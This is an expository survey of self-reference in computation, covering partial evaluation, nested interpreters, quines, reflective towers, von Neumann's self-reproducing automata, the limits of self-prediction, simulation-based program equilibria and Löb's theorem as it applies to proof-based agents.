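The specialiser in Kleene's proof only adds an assignment that fixes one of a program's inputs. A partial evaluator is a specialiser that also carries out in advance every computation that depends only on the fixed input. For example, a program can compute d to the power q by starting with 1 and multiplying by d, q times. With q = 3, the simple specialiser returns the same loop with "set q to 3" in front, while a partial evaluator can return "read d; write d × d × d".

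In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura saw what this does to interpreters. If we build a program called source into the universal program, we get

target = ⟦spec⟧(univ, source),

and then ⟦target⟧(d) = ⟦univ⟧(source, d) = ⟦source⟧(d). So target does the same as source, and if the partial evaluator is good, the interpreter's work of reading instructions has gone. With an interpreter for another language in place of univ, this turns a program in that language into a program in the language of the specialiser, which is what a compiler does. Futamura went two steps further by applying the specialiser to itself. The program ⟦spec⟧(spec, univ) is a compiler, and ⟦spec⟧(spec, spec) is a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

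A group in Copenhagen first ran all of this on a computer in 1985. For a simple Scheme-like language with a natural self-interpreter, Jones cites a theorem that the target program takes no longer than the source program on any input. Partial evaluation can therefore remove all the interpretation overhead when the program is known in advance. It is harder to apply to the factorial program, which starts a new interpreter at every call, so the number of interpreters depends on the input.

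### Open questions and later results

Jones left several questions open in 2013. He asked whether programs can avoid nested interpretation without slowing down every other program, how far a good partial evaluator can speed up p*, and how to bound the running time of p* when p contains loops. He also asked what would change if a language had a self-interpreter with additive overhead, which means that for every p there is a constant c with

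time_univ(p, d) ≤ c + time_p(d) for every d.

Such an interpreter could translate p into the language the interpreter is written in, and then jump to the translation. This requires an instruction that transfers control to data. Ordinary computers can do this because they keep programs and data in the same memory, although that memory is finite. Every level of the factorial program runs the same text p*, so c would be the same each time. The recurrence would become T(n) ≤ s + c + T(n − 1), which makes the total at most proportional to n.

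In *Nesting interpreters*, Tromp (2026) ran and measured a small decoding task under stacks of self-interpreters in two formal languages, the lambda calculus and combinatory logic. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every program from two fixed functions, K and S.

| nested interpreters | steps, lambda calculus | steps, combinatory logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,746 | |
| 1 | 143,176 | 62,490 |
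| 2 | 1,554,114 | 119,378 |
| 3 | 17,928,565 | 158,725 |
| 4 | 209,071,006 | 201,786 |
| 5 | 2,439,995,720 | 248,561 |

In the lambda calculus, each interpreter multiplied the number of steps by 11 to 15, so the factor of 10 in the factorial table is realistic. Five interpreters took 70 seconds in the lambda calculus but only 4 milliseconds in combinatory logic, where each extra interpreter added just tens of thousands of steps.

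Tromp gives two reasons for the difference. First, the system that runs the programs stores them as graphs with shared parts, so when S duplicates an argument, both copies point to the same place. Second, the encoding of combinatory logic is so simple that when the interpreter is applied to the encoded text of another interpreter, it mostly turns into that other interpreter. The first level then runs the program almost directly. A lambda-calculus interpreter has to keep track of what each variable stands for, and this extra layer prevents the same simplification. Tromp doesn't know whether a lambda-calculus interpreter could avoid the extra layer.

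The overhead in combinatory logic isn't quite additive. From the fourth interpreter on, each one adds 3,714 more steps than the one before, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of interpreters. Tromp also used a single input of 13 bits, whereas Jones's definition requires the overhead to stay below a fixed limit for every input. Still, the result shows that stacking interpreters doesn't have to take exponential time.

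Amin and Rompf (2018), in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters*, remove the stack of interpreters by compiling it. They write each interpreter so that the same code can either compute a value or produce a program that computes it. The interpreters in the middle of the stack pass on instructions for producing code without producing any for themselves, so the output is a single compiled version of the user's program with no interpreters left in it. In their small language Pink, computing 9! took 15.5 times as long under the interpreter as in compiled form. In Purple, a more elaborate language, the ratio was 234.

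This achieves much of what Jones was looking for, but their factorial function calls itself in the ordinary way, so it doesn't add an interpreter at each call as p* does. Removing a stack of interpreters whose height depends on the input is a harder problem, and the benchmarks don't test it.

*Tracing vs. Partial Evaluation* describes another method, common in practical language systems, which records the path an interpreter takes through a frequently repeated loop and then compiles the recording. Because a single recording covers many of the interpreter's operations, this can, according to the paper, completely eliminate the interpreter's overhead on that path. The method works for languages such as Python and JavaScript and needs no advance analysis of the program.

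### Reading one's own file or memory

Most programs that need their own source code can get it without the recursion theorem. In Python, a script can begin with

```python
q = open(__file__).read()
```

where `__file__` is the name of the file that contains the script. This line replaces the first two lines of a program made by `fix`. The program doesn't have to store its text twice, and the set-up phase consists of reading one file.

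Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, object that copying a file isn't really self-reproduction, because it relies on an operating system that is not in the file. The Python interpreter and any libraries the script imports aren't in the file either. But a quine also needs an interpreter that isn't in its text, so the two methods differ less than they seem to. Unlike the copying script, the quine can still produce its text if someone has deleted its file, or on a machine with no files. Both the script and the quine describe only their source code.

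A program in a very small language could include the interpreter in its self-description without adding much length. Tromp uses a self-interpreter for the lambda calculus that is 196 bits long, and IOCCC's *Most functional*, his earlier entry in a contest for obscure C programs, contains one of 232 bits, or 29 bytes. However, these interpreters are written in the language they interpret, so a reader must already know how that language works to understand them. The contest entry also includes a 650-byte interpreter in C, but running it requires a C compiler and a computer. A self-description always leaves some layer unexplained, and for any ordinary program this includes the hardware.

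A program that reads its own file can also get the wrong text. Python loads a script when it starts, so if someone edits the file afterwards, `open` returns the new version while Python keeps running the old one. A quine whose code someone has edited by hand has the reverse error, since it runs the new code but prints the old text. A script can reduce the risk by storing a hash of its file at the start and comparing it with the hash of each later reading, though this would miss an edit made between loading and the first reading.

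Python's `inspect.getsource` has a related weakness. It finds a function's source by line number in the file, so after an edit it can return lines that belong to something else.

Reading the code in memory avoids this problem. Python keeps a compiled form of each function f, called bytecode, which a program can read as `f.__code__.co_code`. The interpreter runs this bytecode, so a later edit to the source file doesn't make it wrong. But it leaves out comments and layout, and only someone who knows the right version of the interpreter can understand it. A compiled program can often read its own machine instructions too. Such a program has to leave out the part of memory where it puts the copy, just as Case's mirror robot leaves the writing board out of its drawing.

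### Languages that give access to their own interpreter

A language has reflection if its programs can examine, and sometimes change, the structures that the implementation uses to run them. Python's reflection is limited. A program can list the variables of a running function or replace a function's bytecode, but it can't change how the interpreter executes that bytecode.

Brian Cantwell Smith introduced the language 3-Lisp in 1982. An interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another runs that interpreter, and so on without end, in an arrangement called a reflective tower. A program can run part of its code one level up, where the program's expressions and variables are ordinary data.

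Several later languages, including Black, use the same idea. Amin's *Collapsing a Reflective Tower* describes how a Black program can change any level of the tower, and therefore the meaning of the language, while the program runs. For example, it can replace the interpreter's variable look-up with a version that also counts the look-ups. A quine or a program that reads its own file can't do this, because it obtains only its own text.

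No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, so an implementation has to create levels only when a program needs them. In Purple, which Amin and Rompf based on Black, the interpreter's basic functions are compiled Scala code. The system runs them without going up another level, which ends the regress. A Purple program can replace these functions, but it can't inspect the compiled code. The self-description therefore leaves out Scala and everything beneath it, although the tower of interpreters appears to contain every level.

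This kind of access slows programs down. On the original version of Black, which can't compile programs, adding counting made computing factorials 6 to 7 times slower. Purple can compile a function together with the modified interpreter. For 9! with counting, the compiled version ran about 125 times as fast as the interpreted one.

An interpreted program in a reflective tower reads the same structures that the interpreter uses, so it has no separate description that could go out of date. If the program changes those structures, its behaviour changes too. Compilation makes a mismatch possible again, because a function that Purple compiled before a change to the interpreter contains the old rules until the programmer recompiles it. In the counting example, the counter would stay still while the function runs.

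### Von Neumann's automaton and its blueprint

John von Neumann faced the problem of self-description in the 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. He worked out his answer in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Each cell had 29 possible states, and the machine was a pattern of cells.

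The machine has a universal constructor, a copier and a tape that describes the rest of the machine. The constructor follows the tape to build a new machine in another part of the grid. The copier then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. Like the string in a quine, the tape doesn't describe itself, and it is used first as instructions and then as plain data. Zhang and colleagues point out that Kleene's theorem implies that such machines exist.

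Von Neumann never saw his design run. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation in 1995, in an automaton with 32 states instead of von Neumann's 29. Later 32-state versions are smaller, mainly because they compress the tape, but a 2008 version with the original 29 states is larger. The table compares some of these versions with the loops that Christopher Langton and others designed only for self-replication.

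| design | cells in the machine | cells in the tape | steps to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Nobili, 2007 | 5,313 | 56,325 | 9.6 billion |
| Buckley, 2008, with von Neumann's 29 states | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |
| Langton's loop, 1984 | 86 | none | 151 |
| Byl's loop, 1989 | 12 | none | 25 |

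At a thousand steps a second, the 1995 machine would have taken two years to make one copy, and its designers published it before they had seen it finish a copy. Since 2008, an algorithm that exploits repeated patterns on the grid has cut the time to a few minutes on a desktop computer. The tape of the 1995 machine is 23 times as large as the machine it describes, compared with just over twice in the 2012 version.

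The tape in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine leaves out the rules of the grid, which act as the machine's hardware. If a cell in the body changes but the tape doesn't, the offspring has the old form, because the constructor works only from the tape. Comparing parent and offspring would reveal that the description is outdated. If only the tape changes, the parent stays the same, but the offspring is different and passes the change on. Von Neumann wanted this property because it would allow his machines to evolve and become more complex. In practice, most changes break the machines.

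Langton made his loop much smaller by giving up universal construction. His loop is a closed channel in which a short sequence of signals circulates. The signals travel out along an arm and make it grow forward, then turn left. Repeating the sequence four times produces the four sides of a new loop, and the parent then sends a copy of the sequence into it.

Because the loop is symmetrical, the sequence has to describe only one side. The grid's rules handle the rest, including closing the new loop and starting the next arm at a different corner. Langton's description is short because he designed these rules for the loops. The loops can build only more loops, whereas von Neumann's constructor can build any pattern of inactive cells that a tape describes.

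Von Neumann believed that machines below a critical size could only build machines simpler than themselves. Byl's loop of 12 cells copies itself exactly, so a machine doesn't need to reach such a size just to copy itself. There may still be a critical size for the machines von Neumann cared about, which can build many different things, including more complex versions of themselves.

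## Predicting one's own output by running oneself

A program that has its own text can try to predict its output by running that text. Suppose p runs q on d, prints the result as a forecast, and then computes the real answer. The text of p\* includes the instruction to run p\* on d, so the simulated copy starts its own simulation before it prints anything. Each further copy does the same, and no level ever reaches its answer. The program made from `exec(q)` fails for the same reason.

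The regress starts because the simulation includes the act of simulating. A program can avoid it by forecasting only the rest of its computation. If a function `work` finds the d-th prime number, the program can call `work(d)` once for the forecast and again for the answer. The forecast is correct and comes first, but it takes as long to compute as the answer, and the program could have returned it as the answer. The method also requires that `work` not depend on the forecast. If a program uses its forecast to choose its answer, it needs the forecast to compute the answer and the answer to compute the forecast.

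### The contrary program

Let A be a forecaster, a program that takes a program text and an input and always halts with 0 or 1 as its forecast of what the program will return. From A, the recursion theorem gives a program D that works out its own text, runs A on this text and d, and returns the other value:

⟦D⟧(d) = 1 − ⟦A⟧(D, d) for every d.

A always halts, so D does too, and A is wrong about D on every input. Case's mirror robot used the same trick against forecasts of halting. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) avoids the recursion theorem. Its program R takes a program text p, uses A to forecast what p returns when run on p, and returns the opposite. A's forecast is therefore wrong when R runs on its own text.

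The argument rules out a forecaster that always halts, is always right, and is available to the programs it forecasts. A forecaster can have any two of these properties. The universal program is right whenever it gives an answer, and any program can run it, but it doesn't always halt. The contrary program built from it never halts, like the earlier program h that flips its own answer. A forecaster that returns 1 for every program always halts, and any program can run it, but it is often wrong. If all programs in some language halt, a program outside the language can forecast every one of them by running it, but Higuchi's proof shows that no program in the language can.

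In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a proposed experiment. A single photon enters an interferometer, which splits its path in two and rejoins the paths, and one of two detectors clicks. A controller runs a forecaster on the description of the current experiment to predict which detector will click. It then shifts the phase on one path by 0 or π so that the photon reaches the other detector. A delay line must keep the photon in the device until the forecast is ready and the phase has settled. The forecast fails without any quantum randomness. Adding a random number generator to the forecaster doesn't help, because the controller reacts to whichever forecast it produces.

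The trick works only if the forecaster receives the description of the current run and its forecast can still affect the result of that run. Wani and colleagues suggest blocking this path in hardware, for example with separate memories. The controller could still log the forecast, check it afterwards or use it to set up the next run, and it could react to sensor data as usual. Current quantum error correction systems already lack this path because they read measurement data, not their own program. A forecaster may be accurate on almost every ordinary experiment, since the theorem guarantees only one on which it fails.

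### The sealed envelope

An outside forecaster can keep its forecast sealed until after the event. A person who never learns the forecast can't set out to contradict it, so the diagonal argument doesn't settle how well an outsider could predict that person. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks how well an outside party could predict a human brain without destroying it, and regards this as an unsolved question of physics. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives an example from his own life. For years he studied the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe and felt that he might order anything, while his wife knew that he would choose the half plate of chile rellenos.

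According to Rudy Rucker's notes, quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008), Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour could exist but that no mischievous person would ever learn it. The diagonal argument requires an agent that deliberately does the opposite of what it wants. Gödel held that people don't do this, so he saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do.

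A program may be able to compute a forecast that is hidden from it. The contrary program D contains a copy of the predictor A and can work out its own text, so it can run A on itself to get the forecast. An outsider who applies A to D will therefore be wrong, however well the forecast is hidden. To be right, the outsider needs something D lacks, such as another method or more time. Running D works, but it takes longer than running A alone.

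### How much time a forecast takes

The same argument limits how fast a forecaster can be, even if every program has a deadline. Suppose a forecaster A correctly predicts the output of every program that answers within T steps. Let D be a program that runs A on D's own text and returns the opposite of the forecast, or 0 if the forecast hasn't arrived when D has to answer. D always answers within T steps, so A must predict its output correctly. Any forecast that arrived in time would be wrong, so A must take too long to finish before D has to answer.

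Suppose T is a million, D needs 1,000 steps for everything except running A, and the clock makes A run at half speed. Then A needs more than 499,500 steps to forecast D. A general forecaster might therefore be twice as fast as the programs it forecasts, depending on how much the clock slows A, but it can't be a hundred times as fast.

If A is very long, the 1,000 steps become many more and the bound becomes weaker, because D has to assemble a text that contains A. Theorists avoid this by letting the time limit grow with the length of the input while A stays the same. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time-hierarchy theorem, in 1965.

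These limits apply to methods that must work for all programs. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes about n steps, but anyone who recognises it can calculate n(n + 1)/2 instead. Other programs have no such shortcut. Calude and colleagues prove that no universal computer can produce every result faster than any computer can, itself included, because it would have to beat its own fastest program for each result. That requirement is so strong that the proof shows little more than that every result has a fastest program, whose output nobody can predict early by running another program on the same machine.

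### Lloyd's deciders

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, uses these arguments to explain why people feel that their decisions are free. He assumes that deciding is a physical process and that a computer can in principle simulate the laws of physics, using randomness or quantum hardware if necessary. A decider is anything that answers yes or no to a question. If there is a deadline, failing to answer by then counts as no.

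No general method can tell whether a decider with no deadline will reach a decision, and any general method for predicting the decision of one with a deadline must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd then concludes that a decider able to simulate any decider, including itself, can't answer every question about its own future decisions and takes longer to simulate its decision than to make it. If some wrong predictions are allowed, better methods can reduce the error rate but not eliminate it.

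Lloyd sometimes claims more than the theorems prove. He ends with a test for free will, in which people ask themselves whether they make decisions, whether they reason in a way a computer could simulate, whether they can at least partly simulate themselves, and whether they can predict their own decisions. He writes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, but the proofs show only that each general method of prediction fails on some decisions. An agent that can predict most of its decisions, as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunches, might honestly answer yes to the fourth question.

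### Wolpert's physical computers

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, Wolpert defines a physical computer by two ways of sorting the possible histories of a deterministic universe, one by the computer's input and one by the question it answers and the answer it gives. The definition doesn't depend on how the computer works, so the computer needn't work like a Turing machine. However, someone must be able to ask it any yes-or-no question about the system it is supposed to predict.

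Wolpert proved that no such computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside it before that future happens, even if the computer is infinitely fast or more powerful than any Turing machine. Suppose someone asks one computer whether a second will answer yes, and asks the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ. At least one must therefore be wrong, however fast they are and even if neither has a copy of its own text.

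In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) uses self-reference to show that we could be in a simulation that we ourselves are running. He assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which Turing machines can compute whatever physical processes do. The recursion theorem then allows a computer to simulate the universe that contains it, including the computer and the people who run it. There would be two identical instances of us, which Wolpert regards as equally real. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), his framework also allows closed loops of universes that simulate one another, much as two programs can contain each other's text.

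A universe can contain a simulation of itself without giving the people running the simulation advance knowledge of what they will do. If the results always arrived before the events, these people could read them and do something else.

### A step budget

The simplest way to stop a self-simulation is to give it a budget of T steps. The budget ensures that the program halts, but the recursion theorem supplies a self-simulating program with or without it. Kleene's form of the theorem doesn't require the program to halt. Rogers's form does require a transformation that always halts, but the transformation can take the text x and write the text of a program that simulates x. It doesn't run x, so it halts for every x. Zhang and colleagues build a program with a step budget, which they call an introspection program after a term of Nigel Cutland's. They make the common mistake of writing that the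 recursion theorem wouldn't apply without the limit.

Nested interpretation quickly uses up the available steps. Suppose every level of simulation multiplies the time by 10 and the outermost program can run for a million steps. The last column of the table assumes that each level also takes 100 steps to assemble its own text before starting the next.

| level of simulation | steps it can carry out | steps if set-up takes 100 |
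|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 99,990 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9,989 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 988 |
| 4 | 100 | 88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

A million steps therefore allow about six levels, and ten million allow about seven. If the set-up is also counted, the fourth level runs out of steps before it finishes assembling its text.

A program with a step budget also needs an output for when the budget runs out. Suppose p runs q on d for up to T steps and prints the result, or prints "no answer yet" if there is none. Simulating a run takes at least as many steps as the run itself, and p\* also needs time for its set-up, so p\* can't simulate itself to the end. It therefore prints "no answer yet", which is true of its own first T steps but doesn't help predict what p\* does after them.

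To get an answer from the inner run, the program has to give it a smaller budget than its own. The inner run is then a run on a different input, and it may give a different answer. The contrary program makes this easy to see. The following version uses the function `fix` from before and has a budget of n levels instead of a number of steps:

```python
env = {'n': 6}
exec(fix("if n == 0: a = 0\nelse: n -= 1; exec(q); n += 1; a = 1 - a\n"), env)
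print(env['a'])
```

At n = 0 the program sets a to 0. At every other level it runs itself with n reduced by one and changes the result from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so every forecast is wrong about the level that uses it. For example, the program prints 1 if n starts at 5 and 0 if n starts at 6. It always halts, but a larger budget doesn't make its forecasts any better. If a program's answer changes little from one level to the next, a forecast from a smaller budget could still be useful.

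### Random stopping

A program can also decide at random, at each level of simulation, whether to simulate further. Caspar Oesterheld uses this method in games between programs that can read each other's source code. In the interview *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), he describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Taking the dollar is better for a player whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with $1 each, although they could have had $3 each. In the open-source version, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and makes the choice.

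A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation, but an extra space in one of the texts prevents it. A program that responded to the other program's behavior instead of its text would be more robust. It could run the other program, with its own text as the input, and copy the resulting choice. But if both players submit such a program, each simulation starts another one, and neither program ever returns a choice.

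Oesterheld's solution is the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) compares this bot with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

With ε = 0.05, two of these bots need (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations on average, or 20 runs counting the outermost one. They stop with probability 1, though about one time in 170 they need 100 simulations or more. The innermost run cooperates and every other run copies it, so both bots always cooperate. A player whose program always takes the dollar gets $1, plus $3 in the 5% of cases in which the bot cooperates without simulating its opponent. That averages $1.15, compared with $3 for cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different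 Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the bot also sustains cooperation with programs that search for a proof that their opponent cooperates.

The average running time can be infinite even when the average number of levels is finite. If each level multiplies the time by b, the average time is finite only if 0.95 × b is less than 1. With the factor of 10 from the table, it is infinite, even though the bots stop with probability 1. To avoid this, the bots need an interpreter that handles nested runs without interpreting itself, as Python's `exec` does. Even then, they need about 20 runs on average to reach a result that was certain from the start. Oesterheld agrees with Filan that this is wasteful, and suggests that a compiler could recognise the bots and draw the depth at random without running the simulations.

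Random stopping gives even the contrary program a definite behaviour. If the program returns 0 with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs itself and reverses the result, it returns 1 with probability 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49.

### What simulation can achieve in games

In a game with three players, a bot may have to simulate two opponents. At ε = 0.05, each run then starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs usually grows without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that such bots may never stop. A run stops if it makes no simulations, which happens with probability ε, or if both of its simulations stop, so the probability h of stopping satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% here.

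Their new bots fix the depth before they start. All programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, the bot acts at once. Otherwise it removes one or more numbers from the front of the sequence and simulates all the players, itself included, on the rest. The simulated bots have lower counts, so the simulations must end.

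The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the depth, and for small ε the average running time is infinite. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the bots store and reuse their results, and their rule for choosing an action is fast, the average running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

With shared random numbers, these bots can sustain any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Moshe Tennenholtz proved a similar result in 2004 for programs that compare their texts. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation can't achieve all of Tennenholtz's outcomes if each program has only its own random numbers.

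Their counterexample is a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves the cooperating pirates with nothing. If all three defect, two get 14 and the third gets nothing. If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector. Two pirates can therefore punish a defector only if both hire the lawyer at the same time.

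Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, using a random number that stays the same in every simulation. Each of the others independently detects this with probability at most ¾, so they often fail to hire the lawyer together. Pirate 1 then gets at least 10.75 pieces on average. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring the lawyer, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66, so cooperation isn't stable. With shared random numbers, the others can hire the lawyer at the same time.

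The impossibility result covers all programs that use the other programs' texts only by running them, as long as they don't loop forever to punish someone. Every run has a maximum depth of simulation. If a pirate defects only in runs deeper than a certain level, the other pirates can see it only in runs that are deeper still, and their runs won't always be that deep.

Simulation does better in some other games, even without shared random numbers. If each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the bots can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently. Each player must again get more than the others could hold that player down to.

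In some games, simulating the opponent more than once helps. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double the amount and either returns $4 or keeps all $6. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns the $4. If player 2's program keeps all $6 a quarter of the time, it receives the money in three games out of four and makes $2.25 on average, instead of the $2 it would make by always returning the $4. If player 1's program sends the money only when two independent simulations both return the $4, the same program for player 2 makes only $1.69 on average. Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes programs can sustain by simulation without shared random numbers.

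## Proving what one's own code will do

A proof can show what a program returns without anyone running it, as algebra does for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. An agent that has its own source code can therefore look for proofs about itself instead of simulating itself. It can try to prove what follows from each action and then take the one with the best result, without first proving which action it will take. This avoids the regress of nested simulations but creates another loop, because the agent's choice depends on what it can prove, which may in turn depend on its choice.

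### An agent that chooses by proof

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and should get as much money as possible. The world is a program that calls the agent and pays out the amount the agent chose. The agent has the source code of this program and, by the recursion theorem, its own source code. It must work out the payoffs itself, from two possibilities its programmer listed. Either taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $0, or taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10.

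```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for (x, y) in [(5, 0), (5, 10)]:
        if provable("if agent() = 5 then world() = x,
                     and if agent() = 10 then world() = y"):
            return 5 if x > y else 10
    return 5
```

The function `provable` returns True if the statement, with the numbers filled in, has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs are encoded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about programs and about its own proofs. For now, proofs can be any length. This agent is therefore an idealisation, because the search for a proof might never end and no computer could carry it out.

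The agent takes the $5 because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It ought to take the $10, since `world` returns whatever `agent` returns and the second possibility therefore has a very short proof.

### Löb's theorem

Let ⊢ P mean that PA proves P, and let □P be the sentence of arithmetic that some number is the code of a proof of P. Since PA proves only true statements, one might expect it to prove □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", for every P. Löb's theorem is that PA proves this only when it already proves P:

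if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

If P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof adapts Curry's paradox, which *Löb's Theorem* (2016) explains with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic escapes the paradox because it can't express "true". It can express "provable", though, and the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". The rest of the proof needs three facts about provability:

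- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. PA can check any particular proof.
- **Distribution:** ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
- **Inner necessitation:** ⊢ □P → □□P. PA can prove that it can check proofs.

PA proves every line of the following table.

| | statement | reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | necessitation, from line 1 |
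| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | distribution again |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | inner necessitation |
| 6 | □ψ → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | the assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □ψ → P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □ψ | necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

### The spurious proof

Let P be the agent's first candidate, the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent's first test succeeds and it takes the $5. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument follows the code step by step, so it can be formalized in PA, which gives ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. The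 agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Researchers call this a spurious proof, although every line of it is valid and its conclusion is true. The agent's mistake is to treat P as information about what it would get by taking the $10, when P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

The failure also occurs when the agent searches only proofs up to a maximum length, if that limit is high enough. An agent whose limit allows the short, ordinary proof but not the spurious one takes the $10, but does worse if its limit is raised enough to allow both.

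*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure in DIMCID, a program for the prisoner's dilemma. DIMCID searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects, and it defects if it finds one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) had given an example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But a proof of the conditional "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" makes DIMCID defect, which makes the conditional true, so Löb's theorem applies. With a high enough limit on the proof search, DIMCID defects against every opponent.

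### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to change the order of the search. If the agent tested the pair (5, 10) first, it would take the $10. Examining shorter proofs first would also work here, but in a more complicated world the genuine proof might be longer than the spurious one. A more reliable version goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. For each payoff u and action a, the agent looks for a proof that if it takes a, it gets u, and it acts on the first proof it finds. Because the agent then takes that action, the proved statement can't be true merely because its condition is false. For instance, a proof that taking the $5 pays $10 would make the agent take the $5 and receive $5, so PA has no such proof. However, the agent needs a list of possible payoffs in advance, and it has to finish searching for proofs of one payoff before it tries the next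 lower one. It also ignores any action whose payoff it can't prove, even if that action is the best one.

Another repair, often called playing chicken with the universe, makes the agent take any option it proves it won't take. Before considering payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. If it doesn't, it does the same for the $5. The spurious statement P implies that the agent doesn't take the $10, so a proof of P would trigger the rule. The agent would then take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, P has no proof. Löb's theorem no longer applies because PA can't prove □P → P. To do so, it would have to prove that the rule won't be triggered, which requires proving its own consistency.

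With this rule, PA can never prove in advance what the agent will do, so neither the agent nor any other program that relies on PA can predict its actions this way. The rule also requires a long search before each choice. It is dangerous if the axioms contain an error, because an agent that wrongly proves it won't do something disastrous will then do it.

The agent can instead treat its own output as unknown. It replaces `agent()` in the text of the world with a variable a, finds that its payoff is a, and chooses 10. It proves nothing about its own code, so there is no loop. But finding every part of the world that depends on the choice is difficult. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, an agent that treats only its own output as unknown will conclude that defecting is better whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect. The agent could search the world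 for its own text, but it would miss a copy with one extra space, and no general method can recognise every program that behaves as the agent does.

In one variant, the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible, and it compares the average payoffs of its actions. If copies of the agent draw their random numbers independently, an accidental action by one is no evidence about what the others do. Sharing the random numbers avoids this problem, but then the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are.

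### FairBot

The same loop can also produce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma where programs can read each other's source code, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Because Peano arithmetic proves no false statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is less obvious, because each FairBot seems to wait for the other, so that neither finds a proof and both defect. Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz,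 Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a proof that works even if the two FairBots have different source code.

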